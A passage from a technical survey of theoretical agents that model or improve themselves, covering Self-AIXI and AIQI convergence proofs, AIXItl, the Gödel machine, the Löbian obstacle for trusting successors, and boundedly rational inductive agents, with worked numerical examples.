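With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the average gap is below about 0.018. If $\alpha$ is more than 0.11, there is no bound. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments.

### The dispute over the proof

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrates the problem with an example called "sink or swim", suggested by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. The agent swims well but is not certain that it would choose to swim once in the water.

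Some invented figures show how the agent can get stuck. Staying on the island gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Jumping into the water gives nothing for one step. Swimming then gives 1 at every step, while sinking gives nothing from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, and staying is worth 0.5.

Suppose the agent's self-model gives it only a 40% chance of swimming if it jumps. Jumping then seems worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the agent stays. In fact it would swim, because once in the water its decision rule would choose swimming, with a value of 1, over sinking, with a value of 0. But the agent never tests its prediction while it stays. Two policies that almost always stay can predict its behaviour on the island equally well, even if one would swim in the water and the other would sink. Their relative weights therefore never change, and the agent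 remains 0.4 short of the optimum.

The off-policy condition fails here. The gap is 0.4 on the island and 0.6 in the water, where the optimal value is 1 and the predicted self has value 0.4. The ratio of the water gap to the island gap is therefore 1.5, well above the limit of 1.11. To meet the condition, the agent would already have to expect itself to behave sensibly in a situation it has never been in. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in a similar way, except that its untested belief is about the environment.

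The problem also depends on a detail of the definition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that one of Catt and colleagues' equations does not update the policy weights on the action under consideration, which is inconsistent with the rest of their paper. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a bold policy, which jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and a timid one, which jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. Without the update, jumping seems worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent stays. With the update, jumping is evidence that the agent is bold, which raises the bold policy's weight to 0.9. Jumping then seems worth 0.81, so the agent jumps.

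The update does not always help. If the agent has already stayed once, the bold policy's weight has dropped to 0.1. Jumping would then raise it only to 0.5, so the agent stays again.

Reflective oracles provide a policy class that contains Self-AIXI, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policy class and environment class. Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one. His theorem was that an agent is nearly optimal if it believes strongly enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. He later marked the theorem as broken because such an agent can still underestimate actions it does not take.

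AIXI would jump, since it assumes it will choose well in the water. Wyeth argues that this confidence has its own drawback. He describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to them, each time assuming it would behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn to avoid those rooms.

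### Exploration as an answer

Kim and Lee agree that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and they repair the proof by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step and otherwise follows the original rule.

With $\tau = 0.1$ and two actions, the agent on the island jumps at random in at least 5% of steps, so it should be in the water within about 20 steps on average. There it calculates that swimming is better and swims with probability 0.95. After it swims, it gives less weight to policies that would have sunk. But it also has a 5% chance of sinking at random and never getting another reward. This is consistent with the guarantee, because asymptotic optimality doesn't count the reward lost by falling into a trap.

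Their proof uses the fact that no short sequence of actions is too rare. In this example, each action always has a probability of at least 0.05, so any sequence of three actions has a probability of at least $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. A wrong prediction about what follows those three actions therefore adds at least 1/8,000 of its size to the agent's overall prediction error. As the overall error goes to zero, so does the error after every such sequence.

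The agent's values for actions it seldom takes then also become accurate, and Kim and Lee can bound the full gap without the off-policy condition. At any point, the gap from the optimum is at most the gain available from changing the next action, plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap one step later. Applying this bound repeatedly gives a sum of one-step gains plus a remainder that shrinks with each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the remainder is below 0.01 after 44 steps.

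The repaired agent comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the true environment, and a smaller $\tau$ allows a smaller margin. The margin cannot be zero because the agent never stops exploring. The proof still requires the policy class to contain the agent's own policy. Within those limits, the result settles the dispute for an agent that explores, but not for the original Self-AIXI.

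### AIQI

Self-AIXI needs models of its policy and its environment to calculate its value. Kim and Lee's AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, predicts its returns without either model. A return here is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. With ten levels, for example, a return of 0.57 becomes 0.5.

AIQI keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how returns depend on its history and next action. Suppose their combined prediction for one action is a return of 0.8 with probability 0.25 and 0.4 with probability 0.75, which gives an expected return of 0.5. If another action has an expected return of 0.6, AIQI takes that one, except when it explores at random.

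Like Hibbard's agent, AIQI adds past results to its history, but only once they are complete. If $H$ is three, the return for step 10 depends on the rewards at steps 10, 11 and 12, so it can't be calculated until step 12 is over. AIQI therefore keeps $N$ separate predictors, each given the return only at every $N$-th step. If $N$ is also three, the predictor for step 13 learns from the returns for steps 1, 4, 7 and 10, which are all known by then. The proof needs a larger $N$ because it also covers the predictors' forecasts after several further hypothetical steps.

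Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to give AIQI the grain of truth it needs. Their proof that it can come within any chosen margin of the optimum also gives settings that are sufficient. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, they work out as follows:

| Setting | Sufficient value |
|---|---|
| Probability of exploring at each step | At most 0.001 |
| Levels of return | At least 1,000 |
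| Steps in each return ($H$) | 66 |
| Number of predictors ($N$) | At least 104 |

These settings do not determine how long the agent must learn before the bound of 0.1 applies. The bound applies only once the predictors' error, measured as the largest mistake in the probability of any event, is below about $10^{-129}$. The threshold is this small because the proof has to cover sequences of 39 actions, and with two actions available, some of these sequences could be extremely rare. AIQI may perform well long before its predictors are this accurate, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

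AIQI also depends on learning from its own behaviour. A policy is self-optimizing if it can become optimal given a history that another policy generated. AIXI has this property whenever any policy does. Catt and colleagues prove it for Self-AIXI only by also assuming that the policy it predicts for itself is already almost as good as the self-optimizing one. They have not found interesting classes that meet all their conditions.

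Kim and Lee show that AIQI need not be self-optimizing. In a simple case of their counterexample, each round has three actions. Choosing action 1 three times earns a reward of 1. Starting with action 1 but choosing another action later earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. Suppose an older policy that starts with action 1 completes the sequence only 15% of the time. Its recorded rewards then average 0.15 for starting with action 1 and 0.3 for starting with any other action.

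An AIQI agent that learns from these records starts with something else and earns 0.3 in almost every round, although it could earn 1. Its forecasts are accurate for the older policy but not for its own. The solar controller made the same kind of mistake when it learned from an older program's records and sold its battery charge in the ninth hour. A designer who starts a new agent on its predecessor's data should therefore not treat the predicted values as the new agent's own.

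### Tests on small games

Both groups tested simplified versions of their agents on small tasks. These versions use context tree weighting, a fast method that predicts the next symbol by combining predictions based on recent sequences of different lengths.

Catt and colleagues started with an existing approximation of AIXI, which simulates many possible futures before each decision and chooses the actions in them at random. Their self-modelling version instead chose the simulated actions with a learned model of its own behaviour. Both versions simulated 500 futures for each decision and ran for 10,000 steps. The average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps were:

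| Task | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues found no significant difference on the last two tasks, which were easier. The gains on the other three are large, but each figure comes from a single run. The experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient, but not that it can replace search. Unlike the agent in the theorem, which never explores, these agents also explored at random, with a probability that started at 20% and fell by 0.1% of its current value at each step, giving about 200 exploratory choices in total.

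Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI with the same kind of AIXI approximation on three of these tasks: the grid, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after winning with it. They ran each experiment eight times. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three tasks.

AIQI gained much of its advantage from acting faster. It decided without simulating futures, whereas the AIXI program simulated 200 per decision, or 40 on the grid. Kim and Lee ran AIQI for 100,000 steps and the AIXI program for 10,000. The comparison therefore favours AIQI when computing time is scarce, but it does not show that AIQI learns more from each step. With orders of magnitude more computing, the AIXI program can reach optimal performance. The tested AIQI had no gap between $N$ and $H$, although the proof needs one, so its results do not test the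 theorem directly.

### What the agents learn about their own shortfall

The self-models differ in what they contain and in what their designers can prove:

| Agent | What it learns about itself | What it learns about the environment | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's agent | The values of its past actions, including the effects of changes to its hardware | A model, joined to the self-model in the 2014 version and separate in the book | None |
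| Self-AIXI | Its own policy | A mixture of environments | Nearly optimal in the long run if it explores and its policy class contains its own policy |
| AIQI | The return from each action | No separate model | Nearly optimal in the long run if it has a grain of truth |

Only Hibbard designed his agent to predict the effect of better hardware. The proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume agents with unlimited computing power, which would not benefit from a faster processor.

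None of the three learns its distance from the optimum. Hibbard's agent can learn how much it would gain from an upgrade, but that only compares it with another version of itself. For example, a chess program could predict that a deeper search would raise its rating by 100 points without measuring how far it is from perfect play.

Self-AIXI comes closer, because it can calculate how much better its best next action is than what it predicts it would do. If the true gain from changing one action were at most 0.01 in every situation, the agent's regret with a discount factor of 0.9 could not exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. But the agent has only its own estimate of that gain. On the island, it estimates that changing its next action would gain it nothing, when jumping would gain it 0.4.

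Exploration eventually corrects such estimates for both Self-AIXI and AIQI, but neither agent can detect when this has happened. An AIQI agent with the settings above will eventually come within 0.1 of the optimum and stay there, but it may see no difference between its predictions before and after that point.

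## Proving that one's own program is good enough or can be improved

An agent that learns to predict its own value can be wrong without noticing, like the agent that never leaves its island. A more cautious agent would rely only on judgements about itself that it can prove. Hutter's AIXItl follows only programs that are proven never to overestimate their own value, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

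### AIXItl, a contest of self-rating programs

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter looked for an agent that does as well as any program within given limits on length and running time. Restricting AIXI to environments that short, fast programs can calculate makes it computable, but the resulting agent still searches through every possible future. A chess program that searches this way in a reasonable time plays very badly.

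AIXItl instead runs every program within the limits at each step and uses the best answer. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter pointed out that the difficult part is selecting the best answer in limited time.

His solution is to make the programs rate themselves. At step $k$, each candidate program $p$ outputs an action and a number $w_k^p$, the total reward it claims it will obtain from then on. It may claim too little but never too much, so for every step and every history

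$$w_k^p \le V_\xi^p(h_{<k})$$

Here $V_\xi^p$ is the total reward to expect under AIXI's mixture of environments $\xi$ if $p$ makes all the later choices. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets limits of $l$ bits on each program, $t$ computing steps on each decision and $l_P$ bits on each proof. The agent then works as follows:

1. It goes through every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps each program for which one of the strings is a proof that the program never overrates itself.
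2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. It runs each remaining program on the history so far. If a program takes more than $t$ steps, the agent stops it and counts its claim as 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
5. It adds the new percept to the history and returns to step 3.

Suppose three programs compete to run the solar controller (the figures are invented). The first claims 38 units and would obtain 40. The second claims 30 and would obtain 45. The third claims 60, but AIXItl excludes it because no proof shows that its claims are valid. AIXItl selects the first program, although the second would obtain more. Hutter lists this as a limitation, because AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their good choices with high claims. AIXItl also excludes a program whose claims are valid if the proof of their validity is longer than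 $l_P$ bits or does not exist.

A program can make provably valid claims about its value by calculating it from below. Hutter's scheme sums over more and more of the possible environments, so the total only rises, and a program can stop at any point and claim the total so far. With more time, these claims get arbitrarily close to the optimal value under $\xi$. If that value could also be calculated from above, it would be computable. It is not, so the agent cannot tell how far its claims fall short of it.

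### What AIXItl guarantees and what it costs

Hutter proves that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any program that meets all three limits. The theorem compares the rewards that programs claim, not the rewards they obtain, and each claim assumes that the same program stays in control. Suppose the first program earns 1 unit and then claims only 5, although it would still obtain another 39. A rival that claims 10 and would obtain 10 takes over, and the day's total is 11 instead of 40. Hutter acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that the candidates have to continue strategies that other programs began. This is hard in the middle of a chess game, for example.

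The time for each decision is proportional to $2^l \times t$. With a limit of 100 bits, there are $2^{100}$ strings of that length, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to run them all once. Yet 100 bits hold only 12 characters of ordinary text, fewer than the 40 in the Python program that prints itself.

The preparation takes even longer, because its time is proportional to $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With a limit of 1,000 bits on proofs, the agent would need about $10^{307}$ steps before its first action. These numbers do not grow as the agent keeps running, so the usual comparison of algorithms, which ignores constant factors, leaves them out.

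### How the Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine can speed up its own proof search because its proof searcher is part of the code it may rewrite, unlike AIXItl, whose search follows a fixed procedure. The Gödel machine begins with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and runs the proof searcher alongside it.

The searcher starts from axioms. For the solar controller, they could include the following:

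| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A copying instruction leaves the original bits unchanged |
| Costs and rewards | A million instructions use 0.001 units of energy |
| Environment | The sun's position at each hour of the year |
| Initial code and memory | Bits 7 to 9 of memory are 010 at the start |
| Utility | The total energy exported over the panel's life |
| Mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |

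The code can contain its own description for the same reason that a program can print itself. From these axioms, the machine proceeds in four steps:

1. The searcher tries out small programs that build proofs. Their instructions can only add an axiom, apply a rule of logic or record an observation of the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*.
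3. It tries to prove the target theorem, which states that at some time $t_1$ the expected utility of running *switchprog* is higher than that of leaving the code as it is.
4. If it succeeds, the machine runs *switchprog* at $t_1$.

The time $t_1$ must be slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the theorem is about step 1,000,000 and the check ends at step 1,000,200, the machine cannot use the proof. Apart from this timing constraint, *switchprog* may change any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms. It may even change the utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

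The machine can turn observations of itself into theorems, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output. But the machine cannot reliably read parts of itself that change while the reading routine runs, such as the instruction pointer. It therefore checks whether reading the bits would alter them, and records nothing if it would. It can sometimes work out the missing value from its code.

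The searcher divides its time according to a probability $P(w)$ that its designer assigns to each proof-building program $w$. In phase $i$, it runs each program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A program with probability 1/1,024 that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 20, when it gets 1,024 steps. Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, all phases through phase 20 take at most about two million steps in total, not counting the time to undo failed attempts.

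This search is fast only if the right program has a high probability. A 100-bit program with probability $2^{-100}$ does not run at all until phase 100, which can take $2^{100}$ steps. The Gödel machine may later replace its searcher with a better one, but it has to find the first proof with its initial, slow searcher.

### Why "leave the code as it is" can stand in for an ideal

The target theorem compares a rewrite with leaving the code alone. It does not involve the best policy, AIXI or regret. The unchanged code would keep searching for proofs, so the value of leaving it alone includes the gains from every rewrite the searcher would find later, minus the value lost while searching.

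Suppose the controller would export 1,000 units over its remaining life if it never changed, and 1,050 if it made rewrite A now. If it waited, the searcher would find a better rewrite, and the total would be 1,080 after subtracting the units lost to the search. The target theorem for A is then false, and the controller should wait. If the search were so slow that waiting would yield only 1,040, the target theorem for A would be true.

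The machine only has to prove which of two totals is larger, and Schmidhuber points out that this can be much easier than calculating them. For example, it may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to make the change, without knowing the exact gain. An agent can therefore improve itself without estimating how far it is from an ideal.

This comparison also counts the preparation time that AIXItl's theorem ignores. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that uses AIXItl as its initial problem solver, in an environment that rewards it each time it presses a lever. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's enormous preparation and start pressing. A machine with a life of 100 years could likewise prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. If it received no reward in those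 years and didn't discount later rewards, its yearly reward would then have to rise by more than 11% to make this worthwhile.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite be no worse than leaving the code alone. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that setting off now will not make things worse, and it can settle the details on the way.

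### What the global optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short. The machine can either switch now or continue to search, and continuing to search covers all later candidates, so a proof of the target theorem, that switching now is better, already takes those candidates into account.

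"Global" refers to the rewrites that the searcher might produce, not to all programs that the machine could run. If some program would export 2,000 units but the searcher would never find it, the machine can adopt rewrite A and still satisfy the theorem. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, is the best program the machine can run. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A machine that spent 10% of its time on proofs and found none would probably do worse than its problem solver alone.

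Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose an axiom states that the processor uses half as much energy as it really does. The axioms could still be consistent, but the controller could prove that a rewrite that does more computing is useful when it actually loses energy. Hibbard's book adds that proofs about the world, unlike proofs in pure mathematics, depend on a prior over environments, and that this prior is therefore one of the assumptions of any proof-based agent.

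### Improvements that are real but unprovable

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His second incompleteness theorem shows, for example, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

This can prevent a Gödel machine from making an obviously good change. Suppose that a machine with an unlimited life is searching for a proof of 0 = 1 from its own axioms. It will receive a million units if it finds one. It can instead get one unit by giving up the search now, but never later. If the axioms are consistent, it should give up. But to prove that giving up is better, it would have to prove that the search will never succeed, which means proving that its own axioms are consistent.

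Such cases are artificial. Programmers often adopt a faster program because it passed their tests, without any proof that it is better. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the limits should not worry anyone because people can't do much either where no proof exists. Also, for a machine with limited time, a proof that would take a thousand years to find is no more useful than one that does not exist.

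### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based agent may want to build a successor that finds proofs it could not find itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as tiling itself when it produces a series of successors that reason and pursue goals in the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why such an agent has difficulty trusting its successors.

Suppose that parent and successor use the same proof system, and that each takes an action only after proving that it achieves a goal. The parent wants to prove that building the successor is safe:

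1. The parent knows that the successor will take an action only if the system proves "this action achieves the goal".
2. The parent needs to conclude that the action really does achieve the goal.
3. For that it needs the statement "if the system proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this statement only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal.

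So the parent faces the Löbian obstacle: it would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is good, and would gain little from building a successor that finds better proofs.

The parent also cannot drop the requirement. As Hibbard explains, a successor with an inconsistent system could prove that any action achieves the goal, so the parent has to prove that the successor's system is consistent. A consistent parent cannot do this if the successor uses the same system, by Gödel's second theorem, but it can if the successor uses a weaker one. For example, suppose an agent uses a basic system extended three times, each time with an axiom stating that the theorems of the system so far are true. The agent can approve a successor that lacks the last axiom, but the third successor has only the basic system and can approve no further one in this way.

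*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the obstacle arises even without a better successor. Suppose a machine may act only after verifying a statement, and it builds an assistant that reports finding a proof. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the same system, but from this it can conclude only that the statement is provable. It still has to check the whole proof line by line before it can act, although it knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises when the machine relies on its own abilities, because it may have a short proof that a long proof exists and still have to write out the long one.

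Some of the Gödel machine's rewrites require this kind of trust. Schmidhuber stresses that one proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites that follow from the first. If a faster searcher leaves more time for the problem solver, the machine may be able to prove the benefit directly. But if the only benefit is that the searcher will find later rewrites sooner, the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good before it has identified them, using only the fact that the new searcher will have proved them useful.

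### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is for the designer to let the machine act on a statement if it proves either the statement itself or that the statement is provable. This handles the assistant's report, but Weaver gives two cases that it misses.

In one case, the machine proves "either the statement is true or it is provable" without proving either half. Either half alone would justify acting, but the new rule doesn't cover the combined statement or the machine's reason for believing it.

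In the other, the machine has to establish a general statement about all numbers, and proves only that it could prove each case. It would be convenient if the system could always move from "every case is provable" to "every case is true", but no consistent system of this kind can. To see why, number all possible proofs and consider the statement "proof number $g$ does not prove 0 = 1":

- If proof $g$ does not prove 0 = 1, a mechanical check shows this, so the statement is provable.
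- If proof $g$ does prove 0 = 1, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including the statement.

The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that every case is provable. If it could conclude that every case is true, it would have proved its own consistency.

Weaver's repair uses a notion of assertibility alongside provability. A statement is *assertible* if a perfect rational justification for it exists. The machine may infer from a statement that it is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring a statement from its assertibility. Such a rule would amount to assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use the rule. Weaver also drops the assumption that every claim about assertibility is either true or false, because that assumption would force the system to accept that a contradiction is assertible.

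With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because it has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible, and each rule of logic leads from assertible statements to assertible ones. The designer lets the machine act whenever the machine proves that the relevant statement is assertible. If the assistant reports a proof, the statement is assertible, so the machine can act. In the either-or case, the statement is assertible whichever half holds. If every case of a general statement is provable, every case is assertible, and a further axiom makes the general statement assertible too.

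Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. The machine still cannot infer a statement from its assertibility, so its designer must decide that assertibility is good enough to act on. That decision rests on the designer's confidence in the original axioms, and no system of this kind can fully supply that confidence for itself.

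*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by describing agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs and do not believe contradictions, but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem no longer follows for these agents, because its proof needs the corresponding step from "this is provable" to "it is provable that this is provable". This approach may suit agents that, like people, have incomplete information about their surroundings. It helps less when an agent's beliefs are the theorems of a system like ordinary arithmetic, because the step is always valid there and a designer can't leave it out.

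A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs, but those beliefs are probabilities, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. A parent agent that needs certainty about one successor now cannot rely on those guarantees.

### Hibbard's reply that the universe is finite

Hibbard objects that agents in this universe do not need the arithmetic of infinitely many numbers. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits of information. It therefore has finitely many possible states, and for any fixed limit on its size there are finitely many possible histories, policies and agent programs.

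A statement about all members of a finite set is equivalent to a list of statements about each member. For example, "Every setting of this two-bit switch is safe" means "00 is safe, 01 is safe, 10 is safe and 11 is safe". A logic limited to such statements is consistent and complete, and a mechanical check can decide every statement in it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not apply to this logic, so a parent could in principle determine whether its successor's proofs are reliable.

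This works for small components. If the controller wants to replace a routine whose only input is 20 bits long, it can compare the old and new versions on all 1,048,576 inputs, perhaps in less than a second. But the number of cases doubles with every additional bit. A program with just eight bytes of memory has $2^{64}$ possible states, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 585 years. With 50 bytes, there are $2^{400}$ states, or about $2.6\times10^{120}$, so a list with one bit for each would not fit into Hibbard's universe.

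The finite logic is therefore complete only for a reasoner much larger than the universe it describes, and a parent inside that universe cannot use it to check a successor of any realistic size. The parent needs short arguments that cover many cases at once. Weaver's machine faces a similar difficulty, since it knows that a proof exists but would take too long to write it out. Hibbard considers limited memory, limited speed and inaccurate models more serious problems for real agents than the logical ones. The resources needed to compute his agent's ideal model of its environment grow exponentially with the length of the agent's history.

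### Better programs and new powers

Even a Gödel machine that proved one improvement after another would not become able to decide every kind of question. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that can revise its problem solver, its tests and the procedure that makes the revisions, and can consult a fixed resource such as a database. Lu compares the yes-or-no problems that this agent can always answer correctly with those that ordinary programs can answer using the same resource.

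Agents that rewrite their own code can solve the same problems as fixed programs. One fixed program can simulate such an agent step by step, including every change it makes to its code, and output its final answer. If the agent always answers correctly, so does the fixed program. For example, because no fixed program can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, no self-revising agent can either.

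The result does not limit practical improvement, because it ignores running time. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores its answers in a growing table. If a calculation takes an hour and looking up the result takes a millisecond, the agent becomes 3.6 million times faster on every question in the table, although it could already answer all of them. A controller that has to act within a second may have an answer in time only if the answer is already stored. Lu therefore distinguishes a proof that a Gödel machine's rewrite raises utility from a proof that the rewrite lets the machine decide something it could not decide before.

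To gain that second kind of ability, an agent needs new information from outside. It can answer more questions without any change to its code by passing them to a more powerful resource. A finite list of stored answers is not enough, because an ordinary program could contain the same list.

Lu also asks when a learner can prove that it has nothing left to learn. In one example, a teacher has a secret rule that looks at the last three binary digits of a number. The rule picks some of the three and answers 1 if an odd number of the picked digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner asks about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit:

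| Digits the rule picks | Answer for 3 (011) | Answer for 5 (101) | Answer for 6 (110) | Answer for 1 (001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third question was useless because the answer for 6 always follows from the other two answers. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only one rule remains, and the learner can prove that it will answer correctly for every number. The proof relies on the learner knowing in advance what kind of rule to expect.

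No program can find a sufficient set of questions for every collection of possible rules, even if each collection has only two rules. Suppose one rule always answers 0, and the other answers 1 for the number $n$ if a certain computation finishes within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. If the computation ever finishes, a sufficient set must include a number for which the rules differ. Checking the numbers in the set would then show whether the computation ever finishes, which no program can determine in general.

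## Testing claims of better performance when proof is out of reach

If an agent cannot prove that another way of choosing would earn more, it can try that way and measure what it earns. Oesterheld and colleagues specify which tests an agent with limited computing power has to run. Programmers have built coding agents that edit their own code and use test results to decide which versions to develop further.

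### Estimates, promises and records

Oesterheld and colleagues call their agent a boundedly rational inductive agent. In each round, it picks one option from a finite set and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. In the long run, it must not overestimate its rewards on average.

An agent could meet this requirement by always estimating 0, however badly it chose. A further requirement therefore compares the agent with rival methods, called hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The comparison uses four terms:

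- The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate.
- A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended.
- The *record* of a hypothesis is the sum of reward minus promise over its test set.
- The agent *covers* a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record in the rounds of rejection falls below every negative number.

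Suppose a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 each time, and four tests give rewards of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Its record is the total reward minus the total predicted, or 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8. To keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, the agent has to keep testing it, because no finite number of bad results is enough.

The agent must cover every hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. To do so, it must raise its estimate to match any promise that holds up in tests. Because its overestimation is also limited, it must then earn what it estimates.

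### Betting on distant digits of π

In one of their examples, the agent chooses in round $t$ between a sure payment $x_t$ and a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. By round 100, that is digit number $10^{30}$ or so. Assume that the agent cannot guess such digits better than chance. It still learns to bet well:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least $x_t$.
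2. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so its record rises by 0.01 per test on average. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and for any other promise below 0.5.
3. In the long run, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5, and the agent has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and taking the sure payment when it is above, with exceptions that become ever rarer.

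If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent eventually earns an average of 0.6 a round. Always betting, or always taking the sure payment, would earn an average of 0.5.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The agent also learns to handle the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the risky option pays only if the agent's program picks the sure one. The hypothesis "take the sure option, which pays 1/2" always correctly predicts its payoff, so the agent's estimate must rise to 1/2 and the agent must earn that much. Since the risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent takes the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

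No contradiction arises, because the theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not take. The usual theory of repeated choice does assign rewards to those options, and it requires average regret against the best fixed option to shrink to zero. No deterministic agent can achieve this in the Offer. An agent that takes the sure option in a share $s$ of rounds earns $s/2$ on average. Always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2, and always taking the risky one would have earned $s$ if the predictions had stayed the same. Average regret is lowest at $s = 1/2$, where it is 1/4, but the agent then earns only 1/4. Always taking the sure option doubles both average regret and average earnings, to 1/2 each. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject low regret as a requirement of rationality.

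To show that a program can meet their requirements, they describe an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

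They suggest an allowance that gives the first hypothesis on the list $1/n$ in round $n$. Suppose this hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises 1, and its only rival recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. Its allowances have to add up to a little more than 1/2 before it can win an auction, and it then loses its whole bid. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000, its allowances add up to about 6.9, which is enough for about 14 tests. The agent loses 7 units out of almost 500,000 on those tests.

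The accounts also limit overestimation. No account can fall below zero, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the total of all allowances. After 10,000 rounds this total is about 16, or 0.0016 a round.

### What these agents can and cannot promise

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of these results. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a known amount in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. A similar result holds for options whose payoffs are unpredictable but have a known average.

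The guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent that meets every requirement may make foolish bets about π for its first million rounds. Unlike a bounded-optimal program, which its designer has to find, this agent does the learning itself. The agent also needs more computing time than the methods it tests. If it covers every hypothesis computable within a given growth rate of running time, its own running time must grow faster, though the designer can make the difference arbitrarily small.

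The theory also counts only the immediate reward of each choice. A solar controller of this kind, choosing hour by hour, would learn to sell its battery charge in the first hour, because selling earns a larger immediate reward than an hour of tracking. It would end the day with 18 units instead of 45. The designer could avoid this by making each round a whole day and each option a plan for the day. But that works only if one day's plan does not affect the next day's opportunities, and a plan that includes buying a faster processor would affect them.

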